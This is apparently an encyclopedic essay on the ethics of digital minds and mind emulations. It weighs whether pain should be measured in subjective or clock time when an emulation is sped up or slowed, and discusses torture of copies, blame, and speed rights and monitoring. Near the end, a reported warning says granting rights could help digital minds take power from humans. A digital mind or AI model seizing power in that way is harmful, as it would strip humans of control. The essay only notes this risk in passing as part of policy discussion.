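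Kalish connects this with two ways of thinking about welfare. On the "container view", welfare is something valuable in the universe, and people matter because they hold it. The natural way to measure a pain is then to add up how bad it is at each moment of clock time:

*total = ∫ E(t) dt*

Here E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at time t, so it is negative for pain. On the "subject view", welfare matters because it is good or bad for somebody. Kalish therefore adds it up over the amount of "subject" that it happens to:

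*total = ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt*

T′(t) is the rate at which the subject's mental life unfolds relative to the clock. For an emulation running at a constant speed, this rate is k. If E is −5 for ten seconds of clock time, the total is −50 on the container view, however fast the emulation runs, and −50,000 on the subject view at k = 1,000. The subject view's total has no upper limit, because the calculation doesn't depend on how much of each second is filled with pain.

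The formula depends on the assumption that a faster mind contains more subject in each second. When Kalish put the idea to him, Mogensen asked why we should identify ourselves with our thoughts and not our feelings. If we are our feelings, speeding up our thoughts doesn't add to the subject. Kalish found this hard to reject, since a machine that thought but felt nothing would seem hollow, while a being with only feelings might still matter.

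Kalish's final argument compares the feelings themselves with physical processes in the brain. If a brain runs twice as fast, it fires the same number of neurons and processes the same amount of a hormone in half the time. Finishing sooner doesn't halve the number of neurons fired, and Kalish asks why it should halve the amount of experience. One possible answer is that neuron firings are separate events that we can count, while a steady pain may have no separate events and still be worse the longer it lasts. Kalish lists unchanging mental states among the thesis's open problems. But in an emulation, even a steady pain takes many steps of computation, so Kalish's comparison is stronger for emulations than for minds in general.

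Kalish finds the reply almost believable, but could not choose half a second containing a million subjective years of agony over a second of agony, even without a principle to explain why. Few people could make that choice. Mogensen's arguments show that it is difficult to justify the judgement that the half-second is worse by appealing to felt duration, but he has not shown that the judgement is wrong.

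### What Mogensen concedes

Mogensen does not claim to have examined every possible theory, and he has no proof that a better account of felt duration won't be found. He describes the paper as "throwing down the gauntlet" to people who think felt duration matters. He also allows that speeding up a mind might make its pain more intense or fill more clock time with pain, either of which would be worse. He sees no good evidence that either happens but considers the question open.

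Mogensen also doesn't offer a positive argument for measuring pain by the clock. In the introduction to the 2023 working paper, he called this the natural alternative and thought it more plausible than it first appears. But he also gave some credence to the view that neither felt duration nor clock time matters fundamentally, and that longer pains are worse for some other reason.

Schukraft gave a 70 per cent chance that animals differ in their experience of time in ways that matter morally, but Mogensen suggests 10 to 30 per cent. His estimate is lower because he doubts that the differences matter morally, not because he is more doubtful than Schukraft that they exist. He cautions that the estimate is neither stable nor especially well considered. He also says we should give fast digital minds much less weight than we otherwise might.

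Even if felt duration deserves much less weight, it could still matter a great deal at high speeds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one clock second of pain at k = 1,000,000 is as bad as a million ordinary seconds, and a 90 per cent chance that it is only as bad as one. On average, it is as bad as about 100,000 ordinary seconds, or 28 hours. A jailer who thought Mogensen was probably right would therefore still be taking an enormous risk with the prisoner. Mogensen's own figures were for animals, and he does not apply them to emulations in this way.

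## The same suffering run at two speeds

Someone who thinks a fast emulation suffers more doesn't have to explain what felt duration is. They only need to claim that a subjective year of agony is equally bad however quickly the computer runs it. Mogensen thinks many people hold this view because they imagine the same experiences running at two speeds and cannot see why the speed would matter.

### The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time

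In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, turned the view into a principle. Their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time says that when the duration of an experience matters morally in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". The principle doesn't cover durations that matter only for their effects, such as how long a prisoner's family has to wait for him.

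Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain subjective duration with an emulation that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain and watches the world through a camera. Somebody drops a coffee mug, and before it lands the emulation has finished the morning newspaper and sent a few emails. If the mug falls one metre, the emulation experiences about seven and a half minutes. No drug can produce this effect. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think cocaine probably makes people jump faster from thought to thought, spending less subjective time on each, while the brain's basic processes run at their usual speed.

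They say they formulate the principle without arguing for it, but they give two puzzles that call for a principle of some kind. If a court sentences an emulation to four years, that could mean four years on the outside clock, which the prisoner would experience as four thousand years at k = 1,000, or four subjective years, which would take a day and a half on the outside clock. And if a fast AI and a human are both in pain, it may be more urgent to help the AI, because it goes through more pain for every second of delay. Ordinary ethics has no rule for such cases because human brains all run at roughly the same speed.

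### The sleeping king and the paused upload

Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, had already argued for a similar principle about desires. He assumes for the sake of argument that it is good for people's desires to come true, even if they never find out. Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and long after their deaths somebody has to paint a wall in one colour. Alice wanted yellow all her life, while Bob wanted blue for his first hour and green for his second. Bostrom divides their lives into one-minute slices. Alice wants yellow in 120 of them, and Bob wants blue in 60 and green in 60, so Bostrom concludes that the wall should be yellow. He says that a desire's weight is generally proportional to how long somebody holds it, other things being equal.

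Bostrom measures how long a desire lasts in subjective time. Suppose a man wants it to be morally important that he become king. If every year on the clock added weight to his desire, he could sleep dreamlessly for many thousands of years and wake with a claim that outweighed everyone else's objections. Bostrom finds this absurd, since nothing happened while the man slept that could justify his rule. For the same reason, switching an upload off for a century adds no weight to its desires.

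These cases show only that time without experience adds no weight. Someone who thinks clock time is what counts can agree, because nobody is in pain during a dreamless sleep. Bostrom extends the argument to waking minds by claiming that a slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses after every step. If long pauses add nothing, he reasons, short ones don't either, so the slow upload's desires should weigh no more than they would if the same steps ran fast.

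The reasoning may suit pain better than desires. A reader who commented on Mogensen's working paper imagined two people with the same preferences living nearly identical lives over the same period, one of them at twice the subjective rate. He doubted that the faster person's wish to marry, or to see less suffering in the world, would be twice as important. But he thought that running the same brain events twice as fast should not change the value of the pain or pleasure in them. So one can reject Bostrom's rule for desires and still accept a similar one for pain.

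### Simone's life, simulated twice

Mogensen's version of the thought experiment is about a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record everything her nervous system does from birth, down to the molecules. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times. The computation is identical each time, but they set the hardware to different speeds, so one run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. If Simone lived to eighty, a one-hour run has a k of about 700,000.

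The argument assumes that a computer can be conscious and that each run creates a new person with the same experiences Simone had. It also concerns only the part of welfare that depends on how things feel, so it doesn't matter here that the simulated Simone's husband isn't real. It then goes as follows:

1. Every run feels the same from the inside.
2. So every run is equally good or bad for the person who lives it, as far as her experiences go.
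3. The runs take very different amounts of clock time but the same subjective time.
4. So the best explanation of their equal value is that subjective time is what counts.

Mogensen would grant the final step if the runs were equal in value, but he says no one has given a good reason to think they are.

A blog post, *The Value of Time* (2015), describes a more extreme case. Before you are born, God offers you the same life in either of two universes, one of which runs a trillion times as fast. A life of eighty years there would take about 2.5 milliseconds. The author's intuitions are divided. Our lives wouldn't seem to get better if everything took twice as long, so it is hard to see why they should get worse if everything took less time. Yet a life that lasts only milliseconds seems a poor one. In this case the clocks speed up along with everything else, so one might doubt that the two universes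 differ at all. Simone's case avoids that doubt, because a clock on the wall beside the computer shows which run is faster.

### Which moments to compare

Two experiences can be impossible to tell apart at the end and still differ in how bad they were. Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain plus false memories of five earlier minutes. In the last minute, the person in pain couldn't tell which she was having, but the six minutes are clearly worse. Two experiences feel the same in the sense that matters only if they match throughout, and to check that, we need to know which moment of one to compare with which moment of the other.

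Half an hour into the one-hour run, Simone is forty, but half an hour into a run at normal speed, she is a newborn. Compared by clock time, the runs don't feel the same at all. They match only if we compare them by subjective time, such as her fortieth birthday in one run with her fortieth birthday in the other. Mogensen objects that comparing them by subjective time assumes what the argument is supposed to prove, though he admits that comparing them by clock time would be just as unfair to the other side.

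We could try to be neutral by saying that two experiences feel the same if there is any way at all of pairing their moments so that the person couldn't tell the members of a pair apart. Mogensen tests this on a simple mind that has almost no memory and does nothing except feel pain at a constant intensity. In one case it exists for one second, and in another for two. Pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer:

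*0.25 s ↔ 0.5 s,  0.5 s ↔ 1 s,  1 s ↔ 2 s*

Every moment of the one-second pain can be paired with a moment of the two-second pain that feels exactly like it, so the two pains count as feeling the same. If experiences that feel the same are equally bad, one second of this pain is as bad as two, which is surely false. Lee used the same kind of pairing for five and fifteen minutes of pain, but accepted the strange result.

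A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* suspected that the test was too easy to pass, because the numbers from 0 to 1 can also be paired off with the numbers from 0 to 2, yet the two ranges are not the same. Mogensen replied that his test is stricter, since the paired moments must also feel alike. This condition does make the test stricter in general, but it excludes nothing in the case he relies on, a uniform pain, because every moment of such a pain feels like every other.

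A defender of subjective time can give a better answer by pairing the moments by computational step, so that step one million of the fast run goes with step one million of the slow run. This matches Simone's lives perfectly without mentioning any kind of time. It doesn't match the one-second pain with the two-second pain, because a mind running at the same speed takes twice as many steps in two seconds. Bostrom's measure gives the same result. He considers someone who meditates for an hour on a single unchanging idea, and says that subjective time still passes for her because her brain is active throughout. By that reasoning, two seconds of unchanging pain contain twice as much subjective time as one. So his followers can agree with Mogensen that the longer pain is worse and still believe that Simone's lives are equal.

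This answer isn't neutral either, since Mogensen could ask why we should match steps instead of seconds. The defender can reply that the steps, not the seconds, produce the experience. That is reasonable, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks a pain has a length in seconds just as a thunderstorm does. Mogensen has shown that the lives feeling the same isn't enough to establish that they are equal in value, but he hasn't shown that their values differ.

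### A model that leaves out time

The other argument that Simone's lives are equal appeals to the nature of computation. The standard mathematical model of computation is the Turing machine, in which a computation is a series of configurations, each determining the next. The model does not specify how long the machine spends in each configuration. If a mind is a computation of this kind, it seems that the time the computer takes should make no difference to the mind, or to how good or bad its experiences are.

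Mogensen answers that this argument wrongly treats a limitation of the model as a fact about minds. Critics of the idea that thinking is computation, such as Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, have long complained that the model ignores time. Defenders of the idea mostly reply that one can add assumptions about how long each operation takes. Either way, a model that leaves out time can't show that time is irrelevant.

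The reader who raised the two people with the same preferences thought the argument could do without Turing machines. He imagined two identical brains going through the same physical events, but with every signal travelling twice as fast in one of them. He believed that any plausible theory would give their experiences the same value. Mogensen replied that if this relies on describing the brain as a sequence of states, without saying how long each lasts, the description has the same gap as the Turing machine one. The reader asked what fact about consciousness such a description would fail to explain. Mogensen answered that it would fail to explain only that experience unfolds in time, and he agreed that one could doubt whether this matters ethically. He added that he had tried only to defeat one argument and had not shown that the two brains' experiences differ in value.

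When a whole brain speeds up evenly, the timing of its processes relative to one another stays the same. If what somebody experiences depends on this relative timing, it will be the same at any speed. For example, if an orchestra and a listener's brain sped up by the same factor, she would hear the usual tempo. This supports the first step of the argument about Simone, which concerns the character of her pain, even for people who think timing is essential to consciousness. It doesn't establish the second step, which concerns the amount of pain, because two pains can have the same character and differ in amount.

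Neither rebuttal gives us a reason to measure pain by clock time. Both sides still have a consistent view, and it may be easier to choose between the two views by comparing their consequences.

### A year of pain at four speeds

Suppose a program contains exactly one subjective year of pain, and somebody could run it at any of four speeds.

| Speed-up factor, k | Subjective time in pain | Clock time in pain |
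|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 8.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1 year | 32 seconds |

If subjective time counts, the suffering in all four rows is equally bad, but if clock time counts, the suffering in the last row is about as bad as half a minute of ordinary pain.

Anyone who measures suffering by clock time therefore has to say that speeding up a fixed torment makes it less bad. Someone who found a torture program and couldn't stop it could remove nearly all the harm by moving it to a much faster computer. Roache's thousand years in eight hours and 46 minutes would be no worse than a single working day of the same treatment at normal speed. Happiness would shrink in the same way, so eighty happy years run in one hour would contain only an hour's worth of happiness. A good life would still be good on balance and a bad one bad, but each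 would contain far less happiness or suffering.

The consequences of slowing a mind are harder to accept. A torturer who believed that suffering should be measured in clock time would want to run his victim as slowly as possible. At a k of about 1/526,000, a minute of agony takes a year. The victim would have a minute's worth of thoughts, perhaps scream once or twice, and remember a minute of pain afterwards. It is hard to believe that he suffered as much as someone who was in agony for a year at normal speed.

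Relativity raises a further difficulty, because a clock on a fast spaceship runs slow compared with clocks on Earth. Mogensen's answer is to time a pain with an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer. If a victim is on a ship so fast that a thousand years pass on Earth during one year on board, that clock records one year of pain. But if the ship stays at home and somebody slows the victim's computer a thousandfold, the clock beside it records a thousand years. So anyone who counts clock time must say that slowing the whole ship leaves the pain as it was, while slowing only the computer makes it a thousand times worse. This view is consistent, but the victim would have the same experiences in both cases and may never see the clock.

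*The Value of Time* gives a reason to think clock time could matter. Someone choosing between an hour of torture and a second of torture that seems like an hour might reasonably choose the one-second torture to get it over with. The author suspects that this depends on what one thinks time is. If time really passes, it makes sense to want to leave pain behind quickly. If past and future are as real as the present, each moment of the pain is equally real however short the torture is by the clock. But even if time does pass, the victim of the fast torture has just as much to get through before it ends. Wanting it to be over sooner by the clock is a wish for an earlier finish, which starting the slow torture an hour earlier would also satisfy.

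People who measure suffering by subjective time have to accept that a few seconds can hold a lifetime of harm. In "White Christmas", the officer chooses a setting at which eighty years pass in less than five seconds. They would also have to help the fastest minds first. If a nurse needs ten minutes each to treat a human and an equally distressed AI running at k = 1,000, treating the AI first makes the human wait ten minutes, while treating the human first makes the AI wait almost a week of its own time. This would seem unfair to a human who never got to the front of a queue of fast minds, though it is no odder than giving priority to the patient who would otherwise suffer longest.

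### Pausing and slowing

The nurse could also pause the AI while she treats the human. A paused program has no experiences, so on either view the pause adds nothing to its pain. The pause reduces its pain only if the nurse uses the time to find a cure.

Very short pauses cause a problem for the view that clock time measures how long a program suffers. Suppose someone switches the computer off for nine years halfway through the year of pain at k = 1. Ten years pass, but the program is in pain for only one of them. Now suppose the nine years are divided into equal pauses, one after every step. If a step covers a tenth of a millisecond, there are about 316 billion steps, each followed by a pause of nine-tenths of a millisecond. The program now runs steadily at k = 0.1, and someone who measures pain by clock time but ignores pauses must decide whether it is in pain for one year or ten.

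If the answer is one year, then slowing a program this way doesn't make its suffering worse, which is what Bostrom wanted to prove. If the answer is ten years, short pauses add suffering even though long ones don't. That difference should have an explanation, even if there is no sharp boundary between short and long pauses. Lee's view of experience suggests one. He thinks each experience depends on a stretch of brain activity, parts of which may be too brief to produce any experience alone. If so, a very short pause might fall inside an experience, while a long one would fall between experiences.

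But this explanation fails if we make the pauses longer again. Suppose an experience needs fifty milliseconds of brain activity, which the program simulates in 500 steps, and the operator switches the machine off for an hour after each step. A single moment of pain then takes three weeks. We must either say that the program hurts for the whole three weeks, even though the machine is off for almost all of that time, or accept that pauses inside an experience needn't count toward how long the pain lasts.

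Lowering a real computer chip's clock speed only lengthens the waits between signals, which a commenter on Mogensen's post compared to time spent unconscious. Mogensen concedes in a note that people who believe in such gaps might deny that Simone's runs fill different amounts of clock time with experience. If a machine is slow only because it waits, measuring pain by clock time without the waits gives the same result as measuring it by subjective time. The results differ if the machine is slow because its signals travel slowly. Under the clock-time measure, the badness of a slowed torment would then depend, oddly, on which kind of chip it ran on.

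### Mixed views

Someone torn between the two measures could give weight to both:

*badness = intensity × (w × subjective time + (1 − w) × clock time)*

With w at a half, the year of pain counts as half a year at k = 1,000,000, as one year at normal speed and as about 500 years at k = 0.001. This weighting combines the most alarming results of both views rather than moderating them. Slowing a fixed amount of torment still makes it far worse, and so does speeding up a mind that will be in pain for a fixed hour of clock time. At k = 1,000,000, that hour would count as about 57 years.

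Multiplying the two times and taking the square root would give less extreme results. The year of pain would count as 8.8 hours at k = 1,000,000 and about 32 years at k = 0.001. The only reason anyone has given for why the badness of pain should follow a square root is that the results are less shocking.

Vasco, a commenter on Mogensen's post, instead supposed that time comes in tiny indivisible units and that a mind is in one state during each. In his example, a mind alternates between being unconscious and having an experience worth 1, so four units of time have a total value of 2. Running the mind at half speed repeats each state and doubles the total to 4. Running it at double speed merges the states in pairs, and because he adds their values, the total stays at 2. If the experience were pain, slowing the mind would increase its total suffering, but speeding it up would not reduce it.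 The asymmetry comes from his assumption that a faster mind has more intense experiences, for which he gave no evidence.

The formula with w can also describe somebody who thinks only one measure is right but doesn't know which, with w as the probability that it is subjective time. He can make some decisions without choosing a value for w. If the program will run to its end whatever he does, a faster computer can't make the suffering worse and may greatly reduce it. If the program will run until a rescuer arrives in an hour, it is a slower computer that can't make things worse and may spare the victim most of the pain.

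## From more suffering to a greater wrong

Running a suffering emulation faster can either end a fixed amount of torment sooner or fit more torment into a fixed period. If a program contains one subjective year of pain, running it at k = 1,000 finishes it in about nine hours. But if a torturer runs the program for an eight-hour working day regardless of its speed, raising k from 1 to 1,000 increases the victim's suffering from eight hours to about eleven subjective months.

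If subjective time is the right measure of suffering, raising k adds harm when the torment lasts for a fixed period of clock time, but not when it is fixed at one subjective year, which contains a year of pain at any speed. If clock time is the right measure, raising k adds no harm in either case. So someone who says that speeding up a victim makes his suffering worse must be measuring it in subjective time and assuming that the torment stops at a set clock time.

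In "White Christmas", the police mean to switch Joe's copy off after the holiday, so running it faster makes it suffer longer. Speed would not add suffering if an interrogator stopped when his victim confessed. A victim who would hold out for three subjective months suffers for three months at any speed, and the interrogator gets his answer sooner. Roache's thousand-year sentence is harder to classify. Once a judge has fixed the term, a technician who chooses the speedup k adds nothing to it. But nobody could serve a thousand years without a fast computer or a much longer life, so the technology adds the years by making them possible. If the judge had instead ordered one day in the cell by the clock, a technician who set k to 1,000,000 would himself be adding more than 2,700 years.

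The length of a torment is fixed only if nobody would have interrupted it. Suppose a rescuer will find the program after a month. At normal speed, he spares the victim eleven months of the planned year, but at k = 1,000 the victim goes through the whole year on the first day. Speeding up the program therefore causes eleven extra months of pain, although the torturer's plan has not changed.

### One victim or a thousand

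A torturer with a large computer could run one victim fast or run many copies of the victim. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, list several ways the quantity of conscious experience might vary. There could be more copies, one subject could have an experience many times, or an experience could last longer in subjective time. The table compares three ways of using the same amount of computation.

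| | One victim at k = 1,000 | 1,000 copies side by side at k = 1 | 1,000 copies one after another at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time the computer runs | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total subjective time in pain | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Longest that any one mind suffers | 1,000 years | 1 year | 1 year |

A fast computer can therefore torment either one victim for a thousand years or a thousand victims in turn. The first case differs because a single mind lives through all thousand years in succession.

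The totals in the table assume that every run counts separately. Some philosophers think that if two computers run the same mind through exactly the same events, there is only one experience. On that view, a thousand identical copies suffer one year in total. Bostrom rejects this because it would mean that torturing somebody hardly matters if an exact duplicate of the resulting brain state already exists somewhere. He and Shulman hold that two runs produce "twice as much" experience as one. Their view strangely implies that a computer that does every calculation twice to catch errors might contain two victims when its owner thinks there is one.

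*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is mostly about happy minds, but some of its points apply to miserable ones. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of speeding up a mind to rise roughly in line with its speed at first, then faster as the hardware nears its limits. A torturer who wanted to cause the most total suffering would therefore eventually make copies instead of speeding up one victim further. They also note that speeding up a mind benefits someone who already exists, whereas a copy may be a new person. Likewise, speeding up a victim lengthens an existing person's torment, while copying the victim may create someone just to suffer. This doesn't excuse the copying, since many people who deny any duty to create happy people still think it wrong to create people whose lives will be worse than nothing.

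*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for failing to distinguish one individual whose interests outweigh ours from a crowd whose combined interests do. The distinction matters here because some people doubt that suffering adds up across a crowd. C. S. Lewis wrote in 1940 that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody there feels a double toothache. The philosopher John Taurek argued similarly in 1977 that numbers should not count when we decide whom to save. None of the thousand copies suffers for more than a year, so by this reasoning a rescuer who could shut down only one computer should choose the one running the thousand-year victim.

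Taurek's view also seems to imply that torturing a thousand copies is no worse than torturing one, which is very hard to accept. Alex Voorhoeve and others have proposed a compromise, in which smaller harms add up only if each is serious enough compared with the largest harm at stake. It isn't obvious how this applies here, because a year of torture is about as serious as harms get in ordinary life but is only a thousandth of what the fast victim faces.

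Even people who simply add up suffering should expect one prisoner serving a thousand years to suffer a different total from a thousand copies serving one year each, because the thousandth year of an ordeal is unlikely to feel like the first. The imaginary prisoner who adapts to prison, but never completely, suffers one unit of distress in his first year and 101.8 units over a thousand years. A thousand copies who each served only the first year would suffer 1,000 units, about ten times as much. If despair instead made each year worse than the one before by a thousandth of the first year's badness, the last year would be about twice as bad as the first, and the single prisoner would suffer about 1,500 units, compared with the copies' 1,000.

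Expecting a catastrophe can make pain more intense, as Mogensen accepts, so a victim who remembers nine centuries of torture and expects another might feel each injury more. But dread depends on what the victim believes, and a torturer could tell every copy that it faces a thousand years. Mogensen also mentions the view that changes in welfare matter more the worse off someone is. If that is right, another year of torture is worse for someone who has already had nine hundred years than for someone who has had none, even if it feels the same to both.

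Whether adaptation or despair has the stronger effect probably depends on the treatment. Many people seem to adapt to prison, so imprisoning a thousand copies may cause more distress than lengthening one prisoner's term. A torturer tries to stop the victim from adapting, so a single long ordeal is probably worse than short ones spread across many copies.

### Whether the wrong grows with the harm

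For someone who judges acts purely by their results, the wrong grows in proportion to the harm. Raising k from 1 to 1,000 during a fixed hour of torture makes the act a thousand times worse. This explains why speeding up the mind seems a terrible act in itself, even if the torture has already begun.

But the more harmful of two acts can be the lesser wrong. Suppose a careless technician leaves an emulation with a mild headache for an hour at k = 1,000,000, so that it has a headache for 114 years. If an hour of torture is a thousand times as bad as an hour of headache, the technician has done a thousand times as much harm as somebody who tortures a victim for an hour at normal speed. He may really have done that much more harm, but few people would say that he had committed a greater wrong than the torturer.

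On another view, torture wrongs its victim mainly through the torturer's intent and the power he takes. The philosopher David Sussman argued in 2005 that torture turns a victim's own feelings against him, so that he seems to take part in his own defeat. Sussman's account fits Greta's copy in "White Christmas", who longs so much for something to do that she begs to work for the woman who had her made. It fits Joe's copy less well, because by the end the police want nothing from him.

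An operator can have almost complete power over an emulation. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which a person is vulnerable to someone else if he lacks something he needs to flourish and can get it only from that other person, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. An emulation whose speed only one operator can change is at the extreme, since nobody else can slow it down for a conversation or end its ordeal.

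Chomanski doesn't think such power is always wrong. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent life, but the child will carry a device that lets Balthasar alter its personality or kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks Balthasar is permitted to accept if everyone in his world reliably does what justice requires, but not in a world of sadists, because the answer depends on whether we can expect people to exploit the vulnerability. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would object that being at a master's mercy is bad even if he is kind. On their view, the operator dominates the emulation before he touches the speed setting, and raising k from 1 to 1,000 doesn't increase that domination.

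If torture is wrong because it dominates the victim or violates a right, speeding up the victim to lengthen the torture makes one wrong worse but doesn't add new ones. Similarly, holding a hostage for ten days is worse than holding him for one, but it is still one kidnapping. On a rights-based theory, torturing a thousand copies of a mind involves more wrongs than torturing one sped-up mind, even if the total suffering is the same, because each copy has its own right not to be tortured. The contrast is weaker if someone who suffers for a thousand years becomes, in effect, a succession of people.

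A torturer who speeds up his victim doesn't have to decide every morning to go on, and neither do the police in "White Christmas". One could reply that a long torture at normal speed involves many wrongs because the torturer keeps making that decision. But it would be perverse to count the lack of such decisions in a torturer's favour, since his victim suffers just as much and loses the chance that he will relent.

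### A torturer who doesn't know the speed

Suppose Frank and George each torture an emulation for an hour of clock time, and both believe their machines run at normal speed. Frank's does, but somebody has secretly set George's to run a million times faster (k = 1,000,000), so his victim suffers for 114 years. Frank and George have the same intention and the same power, and each violates one person's right. George's act is about a million times worse if wrongness is proportional to harm, but the two acts are equally wrong if wrongness depends on intention and domination.

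George seems no more wicked than Frank, yet George's victim seems to have a far greater complaint than Frank's does. We couldn't explain that difference by looking only at the torturer's mind. We can accept both judgements if we separate how much blame a torturer deserves from how badly he has treated his victim. Philosophers draw the same distinction when they compare two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom hits a child. Ignorance doesn't fully excuse George, though, because anyone who hurts an emulation on purpose ought at least to find out how fast it is running.

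Harold makes the opposite mistake. He sets his machine to k = 1,000,000, but the control is broken, and his victim suffers for only an hour. Harold has done no more harm than Frank, yet he deserves more blame, because he tried to inflict more than a century of torture. So the speed a torturer intends affects how much blame he deserves, even if he fails to achieve it.

It is less clear that Harold deserves a million times as much blame as Frank. That sounds absurd, perhaps because Frank's act is already close to the worst thing we can condemn somebody for. But people are bad at responding to large numbers, and few can imagine 114 years of torture as anything more than "a very long time". Our reluctance to blame Harold a million times as much is therefore only weak evidence that we shouldn't.

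### Who may set the speed

Sandberg has suggested giving emulations a say in how fast they run. His paper *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he has recommended virtual painkillers for virtual mice and raised the question of "time-rate rights", meaning whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time. He reasons that human rights usually depend on dealing with other people and institutions, and that a very fast emulation is cut off from biological humans because they are so slow by comparison.

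Such a right would have protected Greta's copy from her six months of solitude. The economist Robin Hanson objected to it in *Random Rights Are Bad*, comparing it to a right to a kitchen with certain random spices or a laptop with certain random features. The comparison has some force against making everyone live at normal speed, since some emulations might prefer to run fast among fast friends, but much less against a right to refuse a speed someone else has chosen. Gizmodo's writer wanted to add time-rate rights to his own list, which already included a right not to be shut down against one's will. The list has no explicit right to be switched off on request, though a copy facing a thousand years of torment might want that right most.

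A speed limit alone would not prevent mass torture, because the torturer could run a thousand copies at k = 1. Bostrom and Shulman propose that digital minds should spend the overwhelming majority of their subjective time above the point where life is neither good nor bad, and never fall far below it. This standard covers both speeding up a mind and copying it. They also say nobody should create suffering minds for entertainment, though a contented digital actor could play a character in pain.

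Enforcing any of this requires knowing what happens inside private computers. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that some owners will torment digital minds for pleasure unless something stops them. People can already torture animals in secret, but the writer fears that digital minds could suffer more intensely and perhaps for longer. The writer admits that it is unclear how a computer's speed relates to a mind's. Preventing such abuse completely might require intensive monitoring, which threatens privacy and concentrates power.

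Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor private hardware and suggest something like child protection services. To preserve privacy, a digital inspector could search a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then lose its memory of the visit. It would have to come often, because at k = 1,000,000 weekly inspections would leave gaps of about 19,000 subjective years. Encryption might also make some abuse easier to hide. In 2023 they nevertheless thought it too early to call for government regulation.

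Other work focuses on who might commit the abuse. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who study the risk of suffering on a vast scale, argued that sadistic and psychopathic people are especially dangerous in positions of power, and recommended developing hard-to-cheat tests for these traits. A sadist may be satisfied with any victim, or many, so he has less reason to speed up a mind than someone seeking revenge, who wants one particular person to suffer for as long as possible. Anyone seeking revenge this way would need a scan of that person's brain, so computer security matters too. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour developing brain emulation openly, but warn that openness could be more dangerous if the computers running emulations can't be made secure.

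*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protections for digital people would look like. It suggests considering rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans for damages, and a ban on simulating living people without their consent. That ban would have stopped the police from copying Joe. It would not have protected Greta's copy, because Greta consented to the copying and paid for it. The paper also warns that some rights could help digital minds take power from humans. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed rule on who may set a digital mind's speed.

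Chomanski doubts that a single central authority would protect emulations best and prefers competing institutions. An authority that could inspect every computer might also be able to change the speed of every emulation running on them, which would make it more dangerous than any other torturer. But competition mainly helps those who can leave a bad provider for a better one, which a stolen copy on a private machine can't do.
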